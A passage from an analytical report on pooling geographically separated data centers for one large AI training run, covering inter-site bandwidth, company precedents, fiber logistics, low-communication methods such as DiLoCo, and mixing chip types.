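The design is for new sites, which are much easier to pool than existing ones. One planner chooses the locations, buys identical racks and lays the fiber during construction. A state that takes over several companies' campuses has to accept their locations, equipment and connections. The design is good evidence that distance does not prevent a large synchronized run, but weak evidence of how soon a state could start one.

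Batch size is the most important assumption. Epoch AI extrapolates its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from other researchers' experiments, and notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. Li and colleagues put the useful limit for recent large models at tens of millions. With batches of 63 million tokens, a step in Epoch AI's design would take less than 0.3 seconds, but each exchange between sites would still take more than 0.2 seconds. If the exchanges did not overlap with computation, the run would take almost 80 percent longer.

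The running example would have the same problem with smaller batches. If each batch had 50 million tokens instead of 500 million, a step would take 1 second, and each link would need 144 terabits per second even with full overlap. If the state allowed only 5 percent of each step for waiting, latency on a 4,000-kilometer ring would use 40 of the 50 milliseconds available. Each link would then need more than 14,000 terabits per second to send the data in the remaining 10 milliseconds.

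The two estimates are closer than they look, because DeepSeek-V3 trained on only 14.8 trillion tokens. If the useful batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, DeepSeek's batch scales up to about 340 million tokens for the 430 trillion tokens in the running example. That would shorten the step to about 7 seconds and raise the bandwidth requirements by about half. But nobody has published a test of the rule at this scale, and a state with less text might have to use smaller batches.

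Epoch AI's assumptions about fiber are also optimistic, although they matter less. It assumes that each fiber pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, near the top of the typical range that Patel and colleagues give. If each pair carried only 20 terabits per second, the design would need 300 pairs instead of 120, which would add little to the cost because digging is the main expense.

The equipment on the fiber is a bigger omission. Long routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers, and each amplifier normally serves a single strand, so 120 pairs of strands would need around 14,400 amplifiers. Epoch AI leaves them out of its total and suggests they would add at most $4.8 million, or about $330 each, which seems far too low. The total also doesn't list long-distance transceivers. The network would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. If they cost $5,000 apiece, which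 is only a guess, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost several times Epoch AI's estimate but still only about 1 percent of the whole project, so Epoch AI's main conclusion about cost seems right.

### What companies have tried

Google has the longest record of training frontier models across data centers. *Gemini*, its paper on the first Gemini models, reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of chips in several data centers. Each group held a copy of the model, and Google found its network fast enough for ordinary synchronized training. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar setup with several groups of 8,960 chips each. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest to hardware failures and recovery from them.

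Google does not say how many groups it used for Gemini 2.5 or how far apart they were. Epoch AI guesses from the likely size of the run that it used 2 to 20 groups in two to four nearby buildings. Google does have campuses close enough for this. Patel and colleagues identify three about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs and a fourth about 50 miles away. All four had high-capacity fiber in place or under construction in 2024. The Gemini runs are therefore strong evidence that training can work across neighboring campuses, but not that it can work across a country.

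Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4, according to Li and colleagues. The buildings appear to be roughly 10 kilometers apart, and the links between them have between an eighth and a third of the capacity of the local network. Only 11 percent of the job's traffic crosses between buildings. Li and colleagues report high utilization but do not compare it with utilization for the same job in one building. They also tested links of up to 500 kilometers by sending data through spools of fiber. Transfer times mostly grew in proportion to distance, but the largest combined exchanges needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers.

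Nvidia's test is the best public evidence for longer distances, because Nvidia trained the same 340-billion-parameter model at one site and across two. It first used 3,072 chips at an Oracle data center in Chicago, then 1,536 there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Training across both sites ran at 96 percent of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

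In Nvidia's test, a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two sites. At the usual speed of light in fiber, that implies a cable route of about 2,100 kilometers, or a shorter route with slow equipment along the way. Straight-line distances on a map are therefore a poor measure of a ring's length. The test used only 0.3 percent as many chips as the running example, and its gradient was about 5 terabits instead of 160. Oracle ran both sites, and Nvidia did not publish the bandwidth between them.

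Microsoft has built the network that comes closest to what a state would need. It connects Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that it can also link them to older supercomputers. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 terabits per second. That would be enough for the running example if a single link has that capacity, but he did not say whether it does. Guthrie told Patel that neighboring Fairwater sites would share a faster network of one petabit per second.

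Nadella described the aim as combining the sites for one large training job. Microsoft has shown that a company can build the connections, and its customers may already use them for joint training. But Microsoft has not published the efficiency of such a job, so outsiders cannot tell how well joint training works.

Chinese organizations report similar efficiency over long distances. In 2024 China Telecom said it had trained a model with more than 100 billion parameters across data centers over 100 kilometers apart in the Beijing area, at more than 95 percent of single-site performance. In December 2025 official media reported that a national research network, the China Environment for Network Innovations, could join computing centers 2,000 kilometers apart at 98 percent of a single center's efficiency.

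The second claim is hard to judge without the number of chips and the size of the model. In another demonstration, the network sent 72 terabytes of telescope data about 1,000 kilometers in 1.6 hours, which works out to 100 gigabits per second. The running example would take 40 years at that speed. The network may have faster links, but the demonstration does not show that it could support a frontier run.

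All of the results in this table come from the organizations that ran the projects or from official media.

| Project | Distance | Chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Not published | Several groups of 8,960 | Computing 93.4% of the time |
| Meta's runs since Llama 4 | Around 10 km | Over 100,000 | High utilization, no single-site comparison |
| Nvidia's two-site test | About 1,000 km | 3,072 | 96% of single-site speed |
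| Microsoft's Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Hundreds of thousands planned | None published |
| China Telecom | Over 100 km | Unclear | Over 95% of single-site performance |
| Chinese research network | 2,000 km | Unclear | 98% of single-site efficiency |

### When rivals share no fiber

In the American projects, one company operated all the sites in the run. If a state pools campuses from Microsoft, Google and Meta, there may be no private fiber between them, because each company built its network to connect its own data centers. The US government could avoid much of this problem by choosing sites that already share a network. At the end of 2025, Google alone owned about five times as many chips as the running example uses. But taking all the chips for the run from one company would do more damage to its products and customers than spreading the loss across several companies.

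Rival cloud companies exchange customer traffic in shared buildings in cities such as Chicago and Ashburn, and many of their private routes end there. Engineers could connect two companies' networks inside such a building with short cables and new equipment. The state would then need enough spare capacity between that building and each campus, which large companies are more likely to have than small cloud firms.

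Where the networks do not meet, the state can look for unused ("dark") fiber. Patel and colleagues write that most American cities still have plenty of it, and that cables commonly run along major roads, railways and power lines. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* notes that some of the company's AI network is repurposed fiber it had bought years earlier.

To put dark fiber to use, or "light" it, the state has to obtain the same strands along the whole route, test them and repair bad joints. Then it has to install transceivers at both ends and amplifiers along the way, and connect each campus to the nearest cable. The running example would need between 360 and 7,200 long-distance transceivers, depending on how much of the exchange overlaps with computing. That is a small purchase for the industry, and the state could use a priority order to move it ahead of other customers' purchases.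 Delivery could still be slow in a shortage like that of 2021 and 2022, when some buyers of network equipment waited close to a year.

Switches may need replacing too. Nvidia says ordinary Ethernet switches with little memory for holding data cannot serve long-distance links. Nvidia sells an alternative, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but a switch on a long link does need to hold more data when traffic backs up.

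Companies rarely publish how long this takes. If fiber already passes near both campuses and the equipment is in stock, two to four months seems a reasonable estimate, including several weeks of testing and tuning. Even a 20-kilometer gap in the fiber could add months if crews have to get permits and dig.

A new long-distance route takes much longer. The company Spread Networks needed about a year and a half to lay a cable of roughly 1,330 kilometers between Chicago and the New York area. The cable opened in 2010 and reportedly cost $300 million, four times as much per kilometer as Epoch AI assumes, partly because the company cut an unusually straight path through mountains to save a few milliseconds for stock traders. A government could waive permits and hire more crews, but it would probably still need most of a year for a route that long.

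Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its network in about a year. The industry normally counts each strand in a cable separately, so the cables may be only a few hundred miles long. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion.

| Starting point | What the state has to add | Rough time |
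|---|---|---|
| Campuses on one company's private network | New settings and testing | Weeks |
| Campuses close to dark fiber | Optical equipment, short connections, testing | 2 to 4 months |
| Campuses with no usable route | Permits, trenches, cable and equipment | 1 to 2 years |

China's three state-owned carriers run the country's long-distance fiber, so officials would not have to negotiate between rival owners, although they might still have to connect private campuses to the carriers' cables. Patel and colleagues note that data center companies outside the United States sometimes have only two to four fiber pairs in a city. Even two pairs per link would carry 40 to 120 terabits per second. At those speeds, the running example would take 112 to 136 days with no overlap, so a shortage of fiber would delay a Chinese run but not prevent it.

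These times also affect how easily outsiders could detect a pool. Transformer argues that a developer who hid a training run in many small data centers would still need large fiber projects that are easy to track. That is probably true of new long-distance cables, although Spread Networks kept its plans largely secret from competitors until shortly before its cable opened. But if a few fiber pairs in existing cables are enough, no one has to dig long trenches, and inspectors would have to look instead for fiber leases, orders for optical equipment and new connections at the campuses.

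## Training methods that need less communication

In low-communication training, each site takes many training steps alone before sharing its results, which reduces the traffic between sites. Ordinary data-parallel training needs at least 14.4 terabits per second in the running example, but with this method the ten sites could work over links about a hundred times slower. The same amount of computing may produce a worse model, because the sites no longer do exactly what one large cluster would. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and their main tests used far less computing than a frontier run.

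### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. Each site, called a learner, starts from the same parameters and trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text. It sends nothing to the other sites for H steps, where H is the synchronization interval. During these steps the learner uses an ordinary optimizer, a rule that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters.

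After H steps the learners' copies differ. Each learner subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared starting point, and all the learners continue from there. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give two equations for this, which in simplified notation are:

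**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)**

**new θ₀ = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ)**

M is the number of learners, θ₀ the shared parameters at the start of the round, θₘ the parameters of learner m after H steps, and Δ the average difference.

Suppose three learners start a round with one parameter at 10 and finish with it at 8, 7 and 9. The differences are 2, 3 and 1, which average 2, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 8. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With a momentum of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, it moves the parameter down by 1.9 in the first round. If the next average difference is also 2, it moves the parameter down by 2.7, because both rounds lowered it. If the next average difference is −2, it moves the parameter back up by only 1.1. DiLoCo's developers found that momentum gave much better models than simple averaging.

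DiLoCo reduces traffic but also changes the training itself. Its copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so most gradients are computed on slightly different models. A longer interval between exchanges saves more traffic but gives the copies more time to drift.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but it still sends the whole update at once, so the link is idle for most of the round and the chips are then idle during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, spreads the traffic out by cutting the model into fragments and exchanging them in turn. With 24 fragments and an interval of 24 steps, the running example would start sending a different fragment of about 417 billion parameters at each step.

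Learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and insert the merged version a few steps later. Google's 2026 experiments used a delay of two steps, which would give each exchange 20 seconds in the running example. The merged fragment overwrites the learner's own version, including any changes the learner made in those two steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that overwriting worked better than blending the two versions when there were many learners.

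Streaming DiLoCo also sends each number in the update with 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. For a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that this raised the loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) by 0.09 percent. The loss rose by 32 percent with 2 bits and 83 percent with 1 bit, so 4 bits seems close to the limit for this simple kind of compression.

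In the running example, a full set of 4-bit updates for 10 trillion parameters is 40 terabits. By the ring formula, each link carries nine tenths of that, or 36 terabits, in each direction. If the sites spread this over 24 steps of 10 seconds, each link carries 150 gigabits per second. Over 100 steps, the rate falls to 36 gigabits per second.

| Method | Link speed with full overlap | Link speed if chips wait and the run takes 5% longer |
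|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16 bits | 14.4 terabits per second | 290 terabits per second |
| Exchange every 24 steps, 16 bits | 600 gigabits per second | 12 terabits per second |
| Exchange every 24 steps, 4 bits | 150 gigabits per second | 3 terabits per second |
| Exchange every 100 steps, 4 bits | 36 gigabits per second | 720 gigabits per second |

The overlap matters as much as the longer interval. If the chips have to wait for a 16-bit exchange every 24 steps, the links need 12 terabits per second, almost as much as ordinary training needs with full overlap. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, DiLoCo needed about a tenth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, even though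 it exchanged data only once every 100 steps.

Smaller batches would raise all of these required speeds. With batches of 50 million tokens, a 4-bit exchange every 24 steps would need 1.5 terabits per second, far below the capacity of one fiber pair and about a hundredth of what ordinary training would need. DiLoCo may also make large batches more useful. According to the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, the best total batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model was about 3.5 times as large with eight DiLoCo learners as with ordinary training. If larger models behave the same way, the dispute over the largest useful batch matters less to a state using DiLoCo.

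At 150 gigabits per second, a state would not need its own fiber. Telecom carriers rent out 100 and 400 gigabit-per-second circuits on cables already in service, and a site could use one or two per link. Inspectors would then have little construction or optical equipment to look for. Transformer's argument that fiber projects would reveal a hidden run applies mainly to ordinary training.

### Letting the learners run independently

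Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the learners in step, so one slow or broken site can delay all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, lets each learner train at its own speed. Each learner regularly reports its progress to a central program, the synchronizer, which collects fragments, merges them and sends them back. The synchronizer does little arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors. It has one part for each learner, so a state could put each part at its learner's site. Only data exchanged among these parts would then use the long-distance links.

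The synchronizer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of Google's experiments. It then waits for more learners during the grace window, which is any spare time before the merged fragment is due. In the running example, an exchange over 1-terabit links would take about 1.5 seconds of the 20 available, so the synchronizer could wait more than 15 seconds for slow sites. Faster links would therefore still be useful, because they would let more sites contribute to each merge.

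The synchronizer also gives each learner a weight, calculated as follows:

**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)**

In the running example, a full site processes 50 million tokens per step, or 1.2 billion in 24 steps. If a second site uses the same batch size but completes only 12 steps, its update gets half the full site's weight. If a third site completes all 24 steps with batches half as large, its update gets a quarter of the full site's weight, although it has processed as much text as the second. The formula gives less weight to small batches because their gradients are less reliable.

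Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures and chips of different speeds. For joining distant sites, it matters more whether independent learners produce as good a model.

### What the tests found

Charles and colleagues at Google made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary training and with one, two, four or eight DiLoCo learners, and searched for the best settings in each case. They trained most models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the learners exchanged updates every 30 steps. With eight learners, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, 2.0 percent higher at 335 million and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two learners, the gap disappeared at 2.4 billion parameters.

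With only one learner, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at every size. A single learner has no others to communicate with, so the benefit must come from the outer optimizer. Longer intervals between synchronizations generally made the results worse, but less so for larger models. The best step size for the outer optimizer depended on the number of learners and the interval, but hardly at all on model size. A state could therefore tune it on small models, with little compute, before starting a large run.

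Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested Decoupled DiLoCo on a mixture of text and images, with eight learners and an interval of 24 steps. They reported average scores on seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

| Model and training tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: eight learners | Images: ordinary | Images: eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
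| 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Text scores are almost the same for both methods. Image scores are slightly lower with eight learners in the shorter runs, and equal or higher in the longest. Mixture-of-experts models, the type a state would probably train, also score about the same with both methods, at 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. That result was less certain in advance, because training has to spread the work evenly among the experts, and each learner can do this only for its own text.

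Those experiments tested quality. Google also tested the method over real distances, using a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the sites had only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of network capacity and that training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The exchanges fitted within the time of one training step, so distance barely slowed training. But the researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning an ordinary run would first arrange more bandwidth. They also reported no quality scores for this run, so it shows that the communication works but not how good the model was.

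Volunteer projects have trained larger models over the internet, but without training a matching model the ordinary way for comparison. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, trained it using DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. They computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82 percent of the time computing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent. Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7 percent.

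*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, finished by March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps over connections of no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing. Exchanges for INTELLECT-1 took more than eight minutes, although that model was one-seventh the size.

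The exchange was faster because participants sent only part of each update. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saved most of what it left out and added that to the next round's update. This made the messages 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. The result also shows that 2-bit values can work if the method keeps track of what it leaves out.

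A pool of ten sites would gain less from this kind of compression. Each site picks different numbers to send, so the sites cannot simply add up the updates as they pass around the ring, and every site has to receive the updates from all nine others. In the running example, each link would carry about 10 terabits per exchange in each direction, compared with 36 for plain 4-bit updates. With more than about 37 sites, plain 4-bit updates would require less traffic.

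Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above two models of similar size trained in single clusters, LLM360 K2 (65.5) and Llama 2 70B (65.6). It scored lower on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it got 80.6 against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues note that the models had different training text and recipes, so the comparison is not controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better text could have made up for a loss from Covenant-72B's training method. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method is efficient, though it is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size.

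A large model trained over the internet can still perform poorly. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Consilience used a different method that exchanges compressed updates at every step, so its poor score may be weak evidence about DiLoCo.

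### What extra learners cost

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Assuming that each further eightfold increase has the same effect, it estimates that 10,000 learners would need about 6 times as much compute as one cluster. Google's 2026 results seem to contradict these estimates, because eight learners nearly matched ordinary training.

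Model size is part of the explanation. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, reducing the loss by 1 percent takes about 23 percent more compute. By that measure, eight learners need 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training at 335 million parameters, but only 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion. The baseline also matters, and Epoch AI compares eight learners with a single DiLoCo learner, which does better than ordinary training. Against that baseline, eight learners need about 1.35 times as much compute at 2.4 billion parameters. A state deciding whether to pool should use this stricter baseline, because it could also use the outer optimizer at a single site.

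Near parity on these benchmarks could also hide the loss of a fifth of the compute. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much training text raised the average text score by 6.7 points. On that scale, 1.25 times the compute would add about 0.6 points and 1.5 times about 1.2. Differences this small are hard to detect. In the same experiments, the text score was 55.1 with two learners, 55.9 with four and 54.4 with eight, and this variation looks partly like chance. In two of the shorter runs, the image scores fell by 0.6 and 0.9 points, about the drop expected from losing 10 to 25 percent of the compute.

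Google had also improved the method by 2026. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the learners' differences point in almost unrelated directions. When eight differences are about equally long, their average is only about a third as long as each one, so the outer optimizer takes steps that are too small unless someone retunes it. The newer method averages the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. That image score was clearly below the 37.6 reached with eight learners, so adding learners still seems to hurt performance, at least for small models with short training.

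For ten learners, Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of about 1.6. The results at 2.4 billion parameters, measured against ordinary training, suggest about 1.3, and Google's 2026 results suggest between 1 and 1.3. The running example's 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be worth between 1.7 × 10²⁷ and the full amount. Even the lowest value is more than six times what a single site could do in the same 100 days, so pooling would still be worthwhile.

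A state with good fiber should still prefer ordinary training, which loses only about 5 percent of the time on fast enough links. But if the state first has to light dark fiber, which takes two to four months, it may finish sooner by starting a low-communication run at once over rented circuits. At a factor of 1.6, that run needs about 160 days to match 100 days of ordinary training. This is about as long as waiting two months for the fiber and then training the ordinary way, and shorter than waiting four months. At a factor of 1.3, the low-communication run would finish first in both cases.

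The state could also reduce the number of learners by having campuses that already share a fast network train together in the ordinary way, as one learner. If the ten sites formed four regional groups, the best evidence would be the four-learner runs by Charles and colleagues. At 10 billion parameters, their loss was 0.29 percent higher than with ordinary training, a gap equivalent to about 6 percent of the compute.

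### How far the tests are from a frontier run

The table uses the rule of six operations per parameter and token to compare these tests with the running example.

| Test | Training compute (FLOP) | Running example is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 2.4 billion parameters, eight learners | 7 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 million |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 9 billion parameters, eight learners | 8 × 10²¹ | 340,000 |
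| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion parameters, four learners | 1.2 × 10²² | 220,000 |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 5 billion parameters, eight learners, 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 87,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 43,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5,500 |

The tests that had a matching ordinary run for comparison are thus at least 87,000 times smaller than the run a state might attempt. Covenant-72B is closer in size but has no matching run. At the end of 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteer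 projects could collect enough chips to keep growing that fast.

The methods will probably work better at larger scale. The quality gap between training with eight learners and ordinary training shrank at every increase in model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. Longer training also helped. Google's 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. A frontier model would be far larger than any of these and would train for far longer. Larger models can also be trained with longer intervals between synchronizations, so traffic need not grow in proportion to model size. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore argue that the method reduces quality least in the runs that have the most to gain from it.

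But the gap stopped shrinking in the two largest runs. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to models of up to 2.4 billion parameters imply that four learners should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion and have a loss about 0.35 percent lower at 10 billion. In the actual runs, four learners had a loss 0.26 percent higher than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent higher at 4 billion and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. Poor tuning may explain this, because the researchers estimated the settings for the two larger models from smaller ones instead of searching for the best settings. They consider their forecasts accurate because the losses came within a few percent of the predictions, but errors of that size are much too large to settle a dispute over tenths of a percent.

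Other groups have also had worse results. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training during pretraining. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite this study and conclude that later training stages don't repair such a gap. Covenant-72B's developers had to intervene when progress slowed late in the run, reducing the outer optimizer's step size from 1 to 0.65. A state's engineers would have to make similar corrections on a model more than a hundred times larger, with little experience to draw on.

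Ten learners could probably train a frontier-sized model, though probably not without some penalty. A state could test this with little computing before committing its chips. The 5-billion-parameter run on 1 trillion tokens used as much computing as the running example's pool does in under two minutes, so one site could repeat such tests at a hundred times the size in about a day. If the learners drifted too far apart during the run, the state could also have them synchronize more often, provided it had bandwidth to spare.

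### Ten large sites or thousands of small ones

Volunteer networks face a harder problem than a state would, so their slow progress is weak evidence of what a state could do. Each learner in DiLoCo has to hold the whole model. Training normally takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 terabytes for the model in the running example. About 2,000 H100s have that much memory, so a campus of 100,000 can easily hold the model. Volunteers with a few chips each would have to split the model among themselves and exchange intermediate results over home connections many times per step. The start-up Pluralis Research has trained models this way by compressing those results up to 100 times, but its models have only about 8 billion parameters.

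Bandwidth also differs. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, and at that speed ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years. A 150-gigabit-per-second circuit is 2,500 times faster. Volunteer projects also don't use all the work they receive. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active participants but used the updates of only 16.9, partly because its software limited each round to 20 and rejected work that looked poor or dishonest.

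The biggest difference between volunteer projects and a state run is the supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks communication methods are good enough for much larger internet runs, but it expects volunteer projects to be unable to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. The largest active network it found delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and the running example delivers over 300 times as much. A government that can order firms to provide their chips does not have that limit.

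A state whose chips are spread across many small data centers would lose much of this advantage. If 500 Chinese data centers each had 400 idle H100s, none could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model, so the state would have to train a model about a fifth as large or split each copy across several data centers. With 500 learners, Epoch AI's rule implies that training would need about 3.4 times as much compute, so the 200,000 chips would do the work of about 60,000 in one cluster.

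Scher and Thiergart's warning about sites with 5,000 chips is more realistic, because 5,000 H100s have enough memory for the full model. By the same rule, a million chips at 200 such sites would be equivalent to about 360,000 in one place. This is a long extrapolation from tests with at most eight learners, and the true loss could be much smaller or larger. If the estimate is roughly right, a state that spread its chips across medium-sized sites would lose more than half of its effective compute, but would still have more than three times the capacity of one large campus.

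## Running one job on mixed and failing chips

A national pool would contain many kinds of chips, because their owners bought them at different times and for different purposes. American companies own several generations of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and some AMD chips. Chinese companies own older Nvidia chips, H20s, smuggled hardware and several versions of Huawei's Ascend chips. In a pool of a million chips, at least one would also fail every few minutes. A state can limit both problems by having each site use one kind of chip and train its own copy of the model.

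### How the chips differ

Each chipmaker has its own software for running calculations on its chips. Nvidia's is CUDA, AMD's is ROCm and Huawei's is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the main parts of CANN, including a compiler, a library for communication between chips, and a library of operators, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a general programming framework, and an adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a Huawei operator.

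Code that uses only standard operations needs few changes to run on a Huawei chip. But frontier developers write many custom operators to get more speed out of a particular chip, and engineers have to rewrite these for every other maker's chips. They also have to change how they divide the model among chips, and adapt the tools that save progress and detect faults.

Even chips from the same maker can support different number formats. The H100 can do arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers, but its predecessor, the A100, can't. A training recipe that relies on this format would need changes to run on A100s and would lose the format's speed advantage there.

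*MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) shows that chip memory no longer grows in step with speed. Older Nvidia data center chips performed about 4 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, while the H100 performs about 12 trillion and the H20 only 1.5 trillion. *Poseidon* (2026) gives peak speeds of 376, 313 and 280 trillion operations per second for three versions of Huawei's Atlas A2, and the slowest has half as much memory as the others.

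Peak speed is a poor guide to training speed. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 100-billion-parameter model separately on four kinds of chips from unnamed makers. The chip with the highest peak speed, more than 1.5 times that of an A100, processed only 99.5 tokens per second. Another chip, with a lower peak speed than an A100, processed 143.7. The faster chip had half as much memory as the other, so the engineers had to keep some of its data in the server's ordinary memory and split calculations among more chips. A national total in H100-equivalents would still give that chip more weight, even though it trained this model more slowly.

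### Checking that two chips compute the same thing

Chips from different makers rarely give identical results, because they round numbers differently and add them in different orders. Engineers have to decide whether a difference is harmless or comes from a bug. Tang and colleagues first compared individual operators, then trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four kinds of chip and on an A100, using the same text. They accepted a chip if its loss differed from the A100's by less than 1.5 percent on average. All four passed, with differences of 0.4 to 1.2 percent.

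This check would catch a serious bug, but it is too loose to establish equal quality. Based on the results of Charles and colleagues, a lasting 1 percent difference would be like losing about a fifth of the compute. The differences may also go in both directions and cancel out over a long run, but a 300-step test is too short to show whether they do.

Some faults appear much later. MindStudio's *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide*, written for users of Huawei chips, lists sudden spikes in the loss, results that are not valid numbers, and models that do worse on later tasks. It attributes them to interactions among the data, model, software and hardware, which makes them slow to trace. Even experienced teams can miss such faults. Anthropic, which runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, reported in September 2025 that a compiler fault on Google's chips had sometimes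 made a Claude model discard the most likely next word. The fault affected users for more than a week.

Developers rarely publish how long it takes to move a training program to another maker's chips. The best-known attempt, DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips, failed, reportedly even with Huawei engineers on site. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN. A Huawei-led team has since claimed that it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on Ascend chips. Post-training adjusts the behavior of a model that already works, so this is weaker evidence that the chips can pretrain a frontier model from scratch.

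Several months seems a reasonable planning estimate for a team new to a chip, and there is a real chance the team would fail. A team that already has working code for the chip might need only weeks. The United States could save time by using Anthropic's software, since the company already trains on three makers' chips.

### The smallest useful site

During training, a site has to store much more than the model. It usually needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses. In the running example, this data would fill the memory of 2,000 H100s.

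The chips also need memory for each layer's intermediate results, which they use to calculate the gradient. Engineers can save memory by discarding these results and recalculating them later, but repeating the prediction work can add up to a third to the total arithmetic. A site with 3,000 to 5,000 H100s is therefore a more realistic minimum than 2,000.

The table shows how many chips of each kind it takes to store 160 terabytes, and how many H100s would match their combined peak speed. The figures for Huawei's chips come from *Poseidon*, and the rest come from Meng and colleagues.

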